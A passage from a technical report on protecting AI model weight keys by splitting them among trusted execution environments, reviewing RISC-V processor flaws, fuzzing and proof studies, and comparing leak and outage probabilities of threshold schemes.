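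The C906 and U74 do not execute instructions speculatively, so Spectre and similar attacks do not apply to them. Those attacks matter more for server processors, which gain speed by running instructions early and out of order. Gerlach and colleagues cite earlier work that used a simulator to reproduce Spectre on BOOM, an open out-of-order core from Berkeley. *SpecDoctor* (2022) describes a fuzzer that looks for such flaws in a design's RTL, while the designers can still correct them. The simulated attacks on BOOM show that an out-of-order RISC-V core can have this weakness, but they do not reliably predict how fast a commercial server chip would leak a key.

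Keystone's developers had already advised against using it on out-of-order processors, and there is little sign that chip makers have fixed the problem behind that advice. In their 2026 talk *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, Thomas and Gerlach praised PMP and RISC-V's clean separation of privileges, but criticized chip makers for leaving precise timers open to every program, adding instructions without proper testing and omitting features that limit speculation.

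### Flaws in machine-mode software

RISCover also found a bug in firmware that has the same privileges as Keystone's monitor. On the BeagleV Fire, a development board with SiFive's U54 core, machine-mode firmware handles writes to misaligned addresses. When a program used such a write to store a zero, the firmware sometimes stored −1 instead, which sets every bit to one. A release program that tried to reset a counter or clear a permission flag this way could leave the counter at the wrong value or the flag set.

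An ordinary program could trigger the bug, and RISCover found it in less than five seconds. The bug corrupts data but gives the attacker no direct way to read a share. The latest firmware fixes it, and the researchers do not report a slowdown. A dealer that had approved the old firmware's hash would also have to stop accepting it.

The most exposed part of a Keystone monitor is the code that handles requests. Pott and colleagues describe two interfaces to the monitor, one for programs on the untrusted host and another for enclaves. The host can create enclaves through the first, so an attacker can send the monitor any values. If the monitor failed to check one of them, it might give two programs the same memory, which would expose a key share even on a processor with no flaws.

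Keystone is no longer an active consortium project, so a developer using it in late 2026 would have to look for such errors without much help. A lack of recent security notices for its monitor would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor is safe.

### Bugs in open cores

If a core's RTL is public, researchers can fuzz it in simulation before anyone makes a chip. Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi (2024), in *Cascade*, did this with six open cores:

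1. Cascade generates a long program of random but valid instructions, often about 10,000 of them.
2. A software model of a correct processor computes the values that the program should produce.
3. Cascade uses those values to determine where the program jumps next.
4. The program runs on the simulated core. If the core computes a wrong value, the program jumps to the wrong place and never finishes.
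5. Cascade removes instructions until only those that trigger the bug remain.

A wrong result stops the program from finishing, so Cascade does not have to check every instruction. It found 37 new bugs in the cores.

| Core | New bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| VexRiscv | 14 | Wrong floating-point results after certain earlier instructions |
| CVA6 | 10 | Wrong signs, infinities and status flags |
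| PicoRV32 | 6 | Valid operations that cause errors, and one hang |
| Kronos | 5 | An outdated register value, and a missing error |
| BOOM | 2 | An ignored rounding mode, and a wrong instruction count |
| Rocket | 0 | Only an instruction-counting bug that was already known |

Solt and colleagues classify 12 of these bugs as letting one program make another compute a wrong result. On BOOM, for example, an attacker's program could change how a victim's program rounds numbers. Bugs like this could disturb a model, which consists mostly of floating-point arithmetic, but would hardly affect a program that releases key shares.

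CVA6 is the most relevant of these cores for a server because it runs Linux, although BOOM and Rocket can too. Most of its ten bugs involve floating-point arithmetic, and some were not easy to fix. At the maintainers' request, the team tested a repair to the status flags and found that it fixed one bug but left another.

Cascade did not test Ibex (the core in OpenTitan) or VeeR (the core in Caliptra), so its bug counts are no evidence for or against either. Both are small cores without a floating-point unit, so most of the CVA6 bugs could not occur in them. Fraunhofer AISEC included Ibex in its laboratory work on Earl Grey, but looked for physical attacks rather than wrong results from valid programs.

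Ibex and VeeR are also less exposed, because Earl Grey and Caliptra run only signed firmware on them. GhostWrite, the cache attacks and most of the Cascade bugs require the attacker to run a program on the same processor, so an attacker would first have to find a flaw in that firmware or steal a signing key. On a server with Keystone, the operator can run any program alongside the enclave.

### Bug counts and attention

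A low count in the table can mean that other people had already found most of a core's bugs, so the counts do not rank the cores by quality. BOOM is far more complex than VexRiscv but had only two new bugs, compared with 14 in VexRiscv. One likely reason is that earlier fuzzers had already tested BOOM and Rocket. When Solt and colleagues ran Cascade on an old version of BOOM, old bugs kept almost every program from finishing.

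Public RTL also makes open cores easier to test, which could make them look worse than closed ones. Cascade, for example, needs RTL and cannot test a closed chip. But RISCover needs only the finished chip, and it ran about 18,000 instructions per second on a C906, compared with 110 for Cascade on a simulation of the published C906 design. Its random sequences could also trigger 22 of 23 known bugs from the Cascade study that an ordinary program can reach.

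So a closed design gives a chip little protection from this kind of testing once the chip is on sale. The bugs found in finished commercial chips were also more serious. GhostWrite gives an attacker full control of the machine, while most of the bugs Cascade found in open cores cause wrong arithmetic, false errors or wrong counts.

OpenC910 also shows that a published design can reveal little about a product. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade for 14 days on the published C906 and C910 designs and found only minor errors in status registers. Cascade could not have found GhostWrite, because the faulty instructions are missing from the published code. The flaw behind the C906 halt is in the published code, but Cascade does not generate the T-Head instructions that trigger it. After RISCover found the halt on the real chip, the team reproduced it in a simulation of the published code, which helped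 to explain the flaw.

Better evidence supports the idea that few published flaws can mean only that few people have looked. In October 2025, *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* reported that RISC-V still lacked a test suite for cache timing leaks, and adapted one from Intel processors. Two months later, *Power Side-Channel Analysis of the CVA6 RISC-V Core at the RTL Level* claimed to be the first side-channel evaluation of CVA6. The earlier timing study had covered the same core under its old name, but power analysis of CVA6 was evidently new. It used a simulation of AES software, not a chip. *Assessing Security RISC*, by Khan, Mushtaq and colleagues, also used a simulator to study one of the 2023 cache attacks.

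The processors in new RISC-V servers have had even less time for outside testing. SiFive's P870-D and SpacemiT's V100 were not among the eight models that Thomas and colleagues tested. RISCover found each of its four main flaws in under 50 minutes, so a lack of known flaws is weak evidence that a chip is secure if nobody outside the company has tested it for even an hour.

Intel and AMD processors have had far more scrutiny than RISC-V ones and still turn out to have serious flaws, such as CacheWarp, which undermines the isolation of AMD's confidential virtual machines. The public record therefore does not establish whether RISC-V enclaves or proprietary ones are safer, but it does show that RISC-V chip makers have fewer ways to repair a flaw after a chip is sold.

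### What formal proofs cover

Unlike fuzzing, Cheang and colleagues' proof for Rocket Chip's PMP checker covers every possible address, access size and privilege level. For example, the checker must refuse an access that falls only partly within the range of the first matching entry. Together with Cascade's failure to find new bugs in Rocket, the proof is good evidence about one open core.

Even a correct PMP checker would let an attacker who had taken over the monitor read an enclave's memory, because the RISC-V rules give machine-mode code full access to memory unless a matching PMP entry is locked. The proof does not cover an instruction such as GhostWrite that may never reach the checker.

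Bugs in other circuits can disrupt memory access even when the checker is correct. Cheang and colleagues mention earlier work on security monitors in which a bug elsewhere in the hardware made memory accesses fail although the PMP rules allowed them. The bug did not expose memory, but the proof of the checker could not have caught it.

The memory-safety proofs for part of ACE, IBM's monitor for confidential virtual machines, cover only software. Ozga and colleagues assume that the hardware is correct and that each switch between guests clears all traces from the processor. GhostWrite violates the first assumption. The Ariane study casts doubt on the second, because software alone could not clear that core's hidden state.

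Extending these proofs to a whole system would take a lot of work. Ozga and colleagues cite an estimate that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, so twice as many rules would need about four times as much proof. This is one reason they kept ACE's interface small.

Side channels need a different kind of proof. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) concerns contracts that specify what a processor may reveal about a program through effects such as timing. A developer with a correct contract for a core could check whether a release program ever lets the key share affect something that leaks. Deriving such a contract from the design requires the RTL, so open cores have a clear advantage here.

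Even a complete proof about the RTL would not cover the steps between source code and silicon. Cascade found a bug in Yosys, a popular open-source synthesis program, that turned CVA6's floating-point unit into an incorrect netlist. An equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist could catch that error. Only the maker, or someone testing the finished chip, can find errors in closed parts of a chip or in circuits the maker adds to a public design.

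## What each anchor adds to a set of share holders

A developer who already keeps key shares on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware can benefit from a fourth holder even if it is no safer than the other three. It is enough that an attacker who breaks those three must do separate work to get the fourth share, and that the attacker needs that share to meet the threshold.

### Parties the holders have in common

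The table shows how the six dependencies apply to the open designs. "Shared" marks a dependency on AMD, Intel, NVIDIA or a cloud operator, including Google and Microsoft.

| Dependency | Earl Grey chip with the developer's certificates | Caliptra in an AMD or NVIDIA chip | Keystone or CoVE on a RISC-V server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | lowRISC, Nuvoton and partners; shared: Google | Shared: AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Core's maker and monitor's authors; shared if a cloud company designs the core, as Alibaba does |
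| Fabrication | Foundry unconfirmed | Shared: AMD or NVIDIA, and its foundry | Foundry unconfirmed |
| Provisioning | Silicon Creator (possibly shared: Google), then the developer | Shared: AMD or NVIDIA | Probably the processor's maker |
| Firmware signing | Silicon Creator for ROM_EXT (possibly shared: Google), developer for the rest | Shared: AMD or NVIDIA, with the owner as co-signer | Server's maker for boot code, developer or operator for the monitor |
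| Operation | Developer, if the chip is in its own building | Shared: cloud operator | Shared: cloud operator, unless the developer owns the server |
| Verification of attestation | Shared: AMD, Intel or NVIDIA vouches for the requester | Shared, for the same reason | Shared, for the same reason |

Earl Grey adds the most real differences to a set of share holders. The developer signs the program that releases the share, keeps the chip in its own building and issues the certificates that the dealer accepts. Google is the one cloud company that might still reach the share, since Nuvoton (2024) describes the chip as the result of "years of co-development" with Google. This hardly matters to a developer that rents servers from Amazon or Microsoft. A developer that runs its model in Google's cloud would need to find out who holds the Creator's keys before relying on the chip.

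With Caliptra, the difference is mostly in the label, because AMD or NVIDIA still controls the chip.

A RISC-V server has a different maker, but several of its entries are unconfirmed. For example, its foundry could be the one that makes AMD's processors.

Proprietary holders' labels can also be misleading. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's confidential computing uses a confidential virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor, so an attack on that processor also broke the GPU's attestation. A share on an NVIDIA GPU in an Intel server may therefore depend on Intel as well.

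Two open holders can overlap too, since Caliptra's life-cycle controller is based on OpenTitan's.

### A fourth holder of equal quality

How much these overlaps matter depends on how often holders leak, and nobody has good data on that, so the probabilities below are invented. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends such probability calculations against the objection that attacks are deliberate and therefore not random. Its reply is that the defender does not know what is coming, even if the attacker may. The calculations can also show that one design is better than another across a wide range of values, even if none of the values is accurate.

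Suppose each of three proprietary holders leaks its share with probability 0.05 a year, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, the attacker needs at least two shares. The chance that one particular pair leaks while the third holder stays safe is 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.002375. There are three such pairs, and all three holders might also leak. The same counting works for four holders:

```
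2-of-3:  3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³                      = 0.00725
2-of-4:  6 × 0.05² × 0.95² + 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴  = 0.0140
3-of-4:  4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴                      = 0.00048
```

Adding a fourth holder without raising the threshold nearly doubles the risk of a leak. If the threshold also rises to three, a leak is about 15 times less likely than with the original three holders.

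The ranking stays the same if each holder leaks with probability 0.20 instead of 0.05. The three results become 0.104, 0.181 and 0.027, and the benefit of 3-of-4 over 2-of-3 shrinks to a factor of about four.

A designer might still choose a low threshold to keep a service working when some members misbehave, as Xu and colleagues do in TeeDAO. A TeeDAO committee that tolerates t bad members has 3t + 1 members, and t + 1 shares recover a secret. The smallest committee is a 2-of-4 scheme, which leaks with probability 0.0140 in this model.

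Xu and colleagues also replace the shares regularly, which can help almost as much as adding a fourth holder. The figures above assume that a share stolen in January is still useful in December. If the dealer replaces the shares every month, an attacker has to steal two in the same month. A yearly probability of 0.05 is about 0.0043 a month, so a 2-of-3 scheme leaks with probability 0.000054 a month, or 0.00065 a year. This assumes that the holders erase their old shares and that the thief copies a share and leaves. An attacker who stays inside a holder gets its new shares too.

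### Dependent holders and weak ones

Now suppose the fourth holder is Caliptra on an AMD chip, and AMD hardware already holds a share. If any compromise of the AMD chip yields both shares, the attacker needs the AMD chip and at least one of the other two holders. The other two alone provide only two shares, one too few. At 3-of-4, the key leaks with probability

```
0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.05 × 0.0975 = 0.0049
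```

This is ten times worse than with an independent fourth holder, though still a little better than the original 0.00725. The improvement does not come from Caliptra, since the developer would get the same result by giving the existing AMD holder two of the four shares. Either way, the key is unavailable whenever the AMD chip is down.

A much weaker holder does better if it is independent. Suppose the fourth holder leaks with probability 0.30 a year, six times as often as the others. At 3-of-4, either all three strong holders leak, or exactly two of them leak together with the weak one. At 2-of-4, one strong holder and the weak one are enough:

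```
3-of-4:  0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 × 0.30        = 0.0023
2-of-4:  0.00725 + 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² × 0.30      = 0.048
```

At 3-of-4, the weak holder would need about a two-in-three chance of leaking each year to be as bad as the Caliptra share. Even if it leaked every year, the scheme would be no worse than the original 2-of-3. At 2-of-4, however, the same holder makes a leak more than six times as likely as before. Developers who aren't sure about a new holder should add it only if they also raise the threshold.

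Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about choosing two intrusion detectors. The best pair isn't necessarily the two best individual detectors, because how well a pair works also depends on whether both miss the same attacks.

### Causes that affect several holders

Share holders may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions of a program often failed on the same inputs, although using several versions was still much more reliable on average than using one.

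The probability that two holders both leak is the product of their average probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far their risks rise and fall together. For example, suppose that in nine years out of ten each enclave leaks with probability 0.02. In the tenth year, researchers publish a new technique and the probability rises to 0.32. The average is still 0.05. But two enclaves both leak with probability

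```
0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32² = 0.0106
```

If the holders were independent, the joint probability would be 0.0025, so the covariance is 0.0081. In this example, the correlation raises the 2-of-3 scheme's probability of leaking from 0.00725 to 0.025. The 3-of-4 scheme's probability rises by a larger factor, from 0.00048 to 0.010.

In the extreme case, a single event exposes every holder. If such an event has a probability of 0.01 a year, the key's yearly probability of leaking is at least 0.01, whatever the threshold. The 3-of-4 scheme would leak with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00048, or about 0.0105, and adding ten more holders exposed to the same event could not bring this below 0.01.

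*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an event could arise, with an attack that works on both Intel and AMD processors. The team built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. It cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. The memory encryption on these servers turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time, so the team could recognize repeated values and work out secret keys. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not fix its memory encryption. SecurityWeek notes two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on older DDR4 memory, so this type of flaw is likely to return.

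A single technique does not necessarily expose all the holders at once, because the attacker has to reach each machine. Littlewood and Strigini compare two kinds of attack on the internet's 13 root name servers. Attacking all 13 buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, but exploiting a defect that opened a back door in every server would take little extra effort. TEE.fail is close to the attack on buildings if the holders are in buildings with different operators, and close to the shared defect if one cloud company runs them all.

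Earl Grey avoids this attack because its memory is on the chip, so there is no memory bus to tap. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing defenses so that each is strongest where the others are weakest. The chip has its own weaknesses, but an attacker would need different equipment and access to a different building to exploit them.

The usual 3-of-4 threshold does not preserve this advantage, because an event that exposes the three proprietary holders but not the Earl Grey chip still gives the attacker enough shares. The developer has to make the open holder mandatory. To do this, the dealer splits the key into two random-looking parts that add up to it, gives one part to the open holder, and splits the other 2-of-3 among the proprietary holders. In the small example used for Shamir's scheme, the key 7 could become 4 + 3. The open holder stores the 4, and the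 other three hold shares of the 3.

If the open holder also leaks with probability 0.05, the key leaks under this rule with probability 0.05 × 0.00725, or 0.00036. A 0.01 probability of an event that exposes all the proprietary holders raises this to only 0.00086.

### The cost in outages

Every rule that makes the key harder to steal can also make it harder to recover. Suppose each holder is unavailable with probability 0.01 when a machine requests the key, again independently. A 2-of-3 scheme fails if two or three holders are down, and a 3-of-4 scheme fails if two or more are. With a mandatory open holder, a release fails if that holder is down or if at least two of the others are:

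```
2-of-3:                     3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³                      = 0.00030
3-of-4:                     6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴  = 0.00059
2-of-3 plus mandatory one:  0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00030                         = 0.0103
```

The mandatory holder therefore raises the failure rate from about one request in 3,400 to about one in 97. This table compares the rules, and its third column adds an event with probability 0.01 that exposes the three proprietary holders but not the open one.

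| Rule | Leak, independent holders | Leak with the common event | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | 0.0172 | 0.00030 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.00013 | 0.0101 | 0.0297 |
| 2-of-4 | 0.0140 | 0.0239 | 0.000004 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.00048 | 0.0105 | 0.00059 |
| 2-of-3 plus one mandatory open holder | 0.00036 | 0.00086 | 0.0103 |
| 2-of-3 plus either of two open holders | 0.00071 | 0.0017 | 0.00040 |

In the last rule, two open holders each store a copy of the mandatory part. Either chip can release it, so a release fails for lack of this part only if both chips are down, and outages become almost as rare as under 2-of-3. But a leak from either chip exposes the part. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, roughly double that for a single mandatory holder. This figure assumes that the two chips leak independently, which is optimistic for chips of the same design.

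Signal's key-recovery system uses the 3-of-3 rule. Connell and colleagues require an Intel enclave in Microsoft's cloud, an AMD enclave in Google's and a Nitro enclave in Amazon's, and they put secrecy ahead of availability. Signal can accept the lower availability because users' phones normally keep a copy of the secret and can make a new backup if a holder fails. A model developer would need an offline copy of the key to accept the same risk of permanently losing a holder, and that copy would need protection too.

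### The three choices

**A separate OpenTitan chip under the developer's certificates** is the closest of the three anchors to the model's independent fourth holder. The developer would benefit from buying two chips, putting them in different buildings it controls and using the last rule in the table.

The developer should also install the key share itself. OpenTitan allows a factory to install an Owner's secrets, but the Owner can instead install them after delivery. The developer's server checks the chip against its own list, then sends the Owner's certificate and the encrypted secrets. The server could send the share with those secrets, so the factory would never handle it.

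The Creator can still sign ROM_EXT, and if it also controls another holder, the 0.00071 in the table is too low. Getting chips remains the more immediate obstacle.

**Caliptra in an accelerator the developer already uses.** If the accelerator's maker already controls a share, the key leaks with probability 0.0049 at 3-of-4. This figure assumes that the two holders always leak together, but an attacker might break a virtual machine without reaching the keys that Caliptra guards. Suppose each of the two holders leaks with probability 0.05, but only 0.01 of that comes from events that expose both, such as the theft of the maker's signing keys. The key then leaks with probability 0.0013, well below 0.00725.

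But the release also fails whenever the whole chip is down, because only two shares remain. The outage probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01², or about 0.0101, which is about 34 times that of the original scheme. It makes more sense to use Caliptra's reports to check the accelerator and keep the fourth share elsewhere.

**A Keystone or CoVE service** most closely matches the weak but independent holder, which gives 0.0023 at 3-of-4. The 0.30 figure is a guess based on immature software, processors with little outside testing and memory that may not be encrypted.

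Where the server is located matters more than whether it runs Keystone or CoVE. If it is in a cloud whose operator can already reach another holder, that operator might also read this share from the memory wires, so the two holders are not independent. If the developer runs the server in its own building, the holder is largely independent of the cloud, but an ordinary computer there would be too. The enclave then mainly protects the share from other software on the server. In late 2026, a RISC-V enclave is suitable for a trial at a raised threshold, where a bad holder cannot reduce secrecy, but not as the mandatory holder.

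### Where the shares come together

None of these rules protects the key once a machine has collected enough shares to rebuild it. Littlewood and Strigini describe how several servers can become a "series system", in which breaking one part defeats the whole. The requesting machine is in series with the share holders because an attacker who controls it can get the key without compromising any of them.

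Suppose that machine has a 0.05 probability of leaking the key or the weights each year, independently of the holders. The total risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725, or 0.0569, with a 2-of-3 scheme and 0.0505 with 3-of-4. The fourth holder makes theft through the holders 15 times less likely but reduces the total risk by only about a ninth.

More machines make this worse. If 20 servers run the model and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A developer in that position would gain more by securing the servers or using fewer of them than by adding share holders.

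TEE.fail also applies to the requester, and no holder can detect the attack from the signatures alone. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then forge a report from any computer, even one without a TEE. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model application that still passed the check.

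The same team attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating machine stores the same master key in an SGX enclave. They extracted a private key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Inference servers that all decrypt the same weights have the same weakness, however carefully the developer split the key beforehand.

Signal has a similar limit. Connell and colleagues offer no guarantee to a user whose device is compromised. For servers, Chuang and colleagues suggest that a list of approved processors include only those in buildings known to be secure.
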